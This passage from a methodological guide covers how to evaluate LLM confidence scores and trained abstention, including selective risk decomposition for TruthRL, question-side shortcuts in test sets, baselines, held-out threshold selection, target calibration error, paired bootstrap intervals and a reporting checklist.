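| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Applying a threshold to the starting model beat R-Tuning and UCPO but lost to TruthRL by more than four points. With accuracy training and a probe, the threshold method had the lowest average in every row.

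The probe method's lead over TruthRL is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and the probe method won 17 of the 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. It won all nine on Qwen3-8B but only eight of 18 on the other two models. The three versions also had nearly the same coverage in most settings, so the 27 comparisons provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would. The results suggest that a threshold can compete with trained abstention, but they don't establish that it is generally better.

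To find out where TruthRL's advantage over the starting model came from, Zhang and colleagues split the selective risk into parts. The errors that remain are the starting model's errors, minus those that training corrected (after subtracting right answers that it spoiled), minus those that the system withheld. Dividing by the number of answers given yields:

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

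Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate at full coverage and c is the coverage. G_ans is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given. G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, at a coverage of 72.7%, the parts were:

| | TruthRL | Starting model, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |
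| G_ans | 6.1 points | 0 |
| G_dis | 86.2% | 86.8% |

TruthRL's lead is 5.9 points. Better answers contribute 6.1 points, and slightly worse choices about what to withhold take away 0.2.

Averaged over all nine settings, G_dis was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, but only 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for length-normalised probability. An evaluator who compared TruthRL only with length-normalised probability would have concluded that TruthRL had become much better at choosing when to abstain. A claim about trained abstention therefore needs a comparison with a strong confidence score.

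The split scores every abstention by the starting model's answer. If training taught the model the right answer to a question and the model still abstained, the formula would wrongly count that abstention as a success.

Trained abstainers are also hard to adjust. When Zhang and colleagues set TruthRL's reward for abstaining to −1, the same as for an error, the Qwen2.5 models answered nearly everything. Raising it to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, and raising it further changed coverage little. A probe added to a trained abstainer can withhold more of its answers but can't recover answers it never gave, so it yields only the part of the curve at or below the model's own coverage. An evaluator should compare this partial curve with a full one only over the coverages they share.

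A fair comparison also requires the judge to grade trained and untrained models by the same standard. Zhang and colleagues had people mark 100 outputs from each of three stages: before training, after accuracy training and after TruthRL. The judge had marked eight, nine and eight correct answers as wrong, which gives little sign of bias towards any stage.

### Test sets where the question gives the result away

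A confidence score can do well even if it depends only on the kind of question and not on the particular answer. In this invented example, the score has only two values, one for each half of a 2,000-question test set.

| Test set | AUROC within a half | AUROC for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy questions (90% right) and 1,000 hard ones (30% right) | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 answerable questions (70% right) and 1,000 unanswerable ones | 0.50 (answerable half) | 0.88 |

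On the first set, accepting only the easy half lowers the error rate from 40% to 10%, even though the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either half.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found several shortcuts in common question sets that help predict a model's errors from the question alone. A model may be strong in one subject and weak in another, so the subject predicts its errors. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open-ended ones. Incomplete reference answers can also make errors look more common in some subjects than they are.

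They also criticise SelfAware, a test that asks models to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable regardless of what a model knows. Good results on it show that a model understands the question, but not that it recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well question information alone predicts errors and subtracting this from the full result. The subtraction assumes question information and model information add up, which is only approximately true when they overlap. A simpler check is to use each dataset's average accuracy, measured on other questions, as the confidence score. If this score does nearly as well as the method under test, the method may only be detecting which dataset a question comes from. The evaluator can also compute AUROC using only pairs of answers from the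 same dataset.

Recognising hard subjects is a fair advantage when an operator's users send the same mixture of subjects as the test, because it will prevent real errors. The benefit disappears when the mixture changes or when all questions come from one subject, so a report should give results for each dataset as well as the pooled result.

The text of the answers can also reveal whether they are correct. Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined six test sets, four of which put prepared answers in the prompt instead of letting the model write its own. On HaluEval, one of the four, simply comparing the answers' wording with the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. Methods that read the model's internal activations can use the same shortcut, because the prompt contains the correct answer as well as a false one. Methods that used it scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on such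 sets but fell close to chance without it. On RAGTruth, where models had written their answers freely, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

### Baselines to include

The minimum baseline is random ordering, and the evaluator can calculate its expected result from accuracy alone. For a cascade, the random deferral baseline must have the same total budget as the method being tested.

Answer length is another baseline that takes little compute. Santilli and colleagues showed that it can look good because of a biased judge, but it can also predict real errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted one model's answers into five groups by length. The share containing false claims was 27% in the shortest group and 85% in the longest. If the share rose evenly across the groups, length alone would have an AUROC of about 0.74, so a more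 complicated score with the same AUROC on those answers would not be evidence of an improvement over length.

Plain sequence probability often provides a stricter test than its length-normalised version. Phalod's results for Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA show why both belong in a comparison:

| Confidence score | AUROC | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.593 | 0.416 |
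| Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.371 |
| Sequence probability | 0.742 | 0.266 |

Self-verification needs another run of the model. It looks worthwhile beside the length-normalised score but not beside sequence probability, which needs no extra run. (As on ARC-Challenge, part of its lower AURC may come from picking better answers.)

When the answers are labels, a baseline that always gives the same label is worth including. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, six models were about 40% accurate at checking scientific claims from SciFact. When the researchers switched off the step that checks the evidence, the system gave the same default label every time and scored 100%, with an AURC of zero. The paper rightly warns against treating this result as evidence of good reasoning. A constant answer can score 100% only if every test item has the same label, so small differences between models on that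 test are a poor measure of their ability to judge evidence.

Baselines for deferral must include the model alone and the fallback alone. In the ten-answer example, the team was ten points more accurate than the model but no more accurate than the person working alone.

### Choosing the threshold on separate questions

An operator has to set the threshold before knowing which answers are wrong, so a fair test requires choosing it before scoring the test answers. Phillips and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each source: 700 to train probes, 150 to choose thresholds and 150 to measure the results. For each target risk, they picked the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate on the threshold-selection questions at or below the target.

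Target calibration error (TCE) is the gap between the target risk and the risk on the test questions, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%.

A score can rank answers well and still miss its targets. On biomedical questions answered by Qwen3-4B, a trained probe had a slightly better excess AURC than semantic entropy (0.201 against 0.210) but a much worse TCE (0.389 against 0.197). Both TCE values are imprecise, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.07.

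TCE depends heavily on how it scores a threshold that accepts no test answers. Phillips and colleagues use the model's overall error rate as the test risk in that case, so a system that always abstains gets the same TCE as one that always answers. For Gemma 3 4B on a set of medical questions, six of seven methods had an identical TCE of 0.657. A system that never answers would get about the same score under this rule, since the overall error rate was 83% and the targets averaged 17.5%. Evaluators should therefore report coverage with TCE and list the targets at which the system gave no answers.

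TCE also counts a risk five points below the target the same as one five points above it, though only the second is dangerous. It includes chance variation as well. If a threshold accepts 30 test answers and its true risk is exactly 10%, the observed risk will still differ from 10% by about four points on average.

Choosing the threshold on the test questions makes the results look better than they are. Suppose ten settings all have a true risk of 10%, and each accepts a separate group of 100 answers. The lowest of the ten observed risks will average about 5.7%. Real settings accept some of the same answers, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The same happens when a researcher tries many confidence scores or prompts and reports the best.

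An operator who must keep risk below a target can require the upper limit of the confidence interval on the separate questions to be below that target. This may take more data than people expect, since showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% requires 59 accepted answers even if none are wrong.

### Intervals and repeated runs

Low coverage leaves few errors to count, which makes estimates of selective risk imprecise. Four errors in 200 accepted answers give a selective risk of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true risks of 2% and 4%, an evaluator needs about 1,100 accepted answers from each method if the two samples are independent. At 20% coverage, that requires more than 5,000 questions per method.

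When two methods answer the same questions, a *paired bootstrap* gives a more precise comparison:

1. Draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For each question drawn, take both methods' answers, marks and confidence scores.
3. Compute the chosen metric for both methods and record the difference.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

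Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 770. Both are right on 750, only A on 50 and only B on 20. Treating the results as independent gives A a lead of 3 percentage points, plus or minus 3.6. Pairing them narrows the margin of error to 1.6 points, so the interval excludes zero.

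Phalod used 2,000 paired resamples to compare self-verification with length-normalised probability. On ARC-Challenge, the gain in AUROC for Qwen-7B was 0.331, with an interval from 0.293 to 0.369. For the small model TinyLlama it was 0.041, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.095, so there may be no gain. The paper reports 20 such intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons. If no true differences existed, about one of them would still exclude zero by chance.

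The bootstrap fails when the accepted answers contain no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval has zero width. An exact binomial interval avoids this. With no errors in 200 answers, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.5%.

Resampling questions also doesn't show how much the result would change if the model answered them again. Outputs can vary between runs even without random sampling. Zhang and colleagues used settings meant to produce the same answer every time, so G_ans should have been zero for every threshold on the starting model, but in two cases it was 0.25 and 0.32 points. An evaluator should repeat the generation and the judging, and also the training when comparing trained methods. As with several judges' votes on one answer, all repeats of a question count as one observation, so they have to stay together in the bootstrap.

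### Reporting checklist

- **Questions:** the number from each source, any exclusions, and separate results for each dataset and for unanswerable questions.
- **Answers:** the model, prompt and generation settings, and whether all confidence scores rate the same answers.
- **Marks:** the judge, its error rates against human marks, and how it treats refusals.
- **Quality:** accuracy, AUROC, and AURC or AUGRC, with the formula used.
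- **Operating point:** coverage, selective risk and number of errors at a threshold chosen on separate questions, next to the target risk.
- **Trained abstention:** selective risk at matched coverage against a strong confidence score.
- **Deferral:** team accuracy with the fallback's actual answers, next to the model alone and the fallback alone.
- **Baselines:** random ordering, answer length and plain sequence probability.
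- **Cost:** extra model runs, labelled examples and the fallback's time or price.
- **Uncertainty:** paired intervals for differences, the number of repeated runs, and how many methods and settings the researchers tried.
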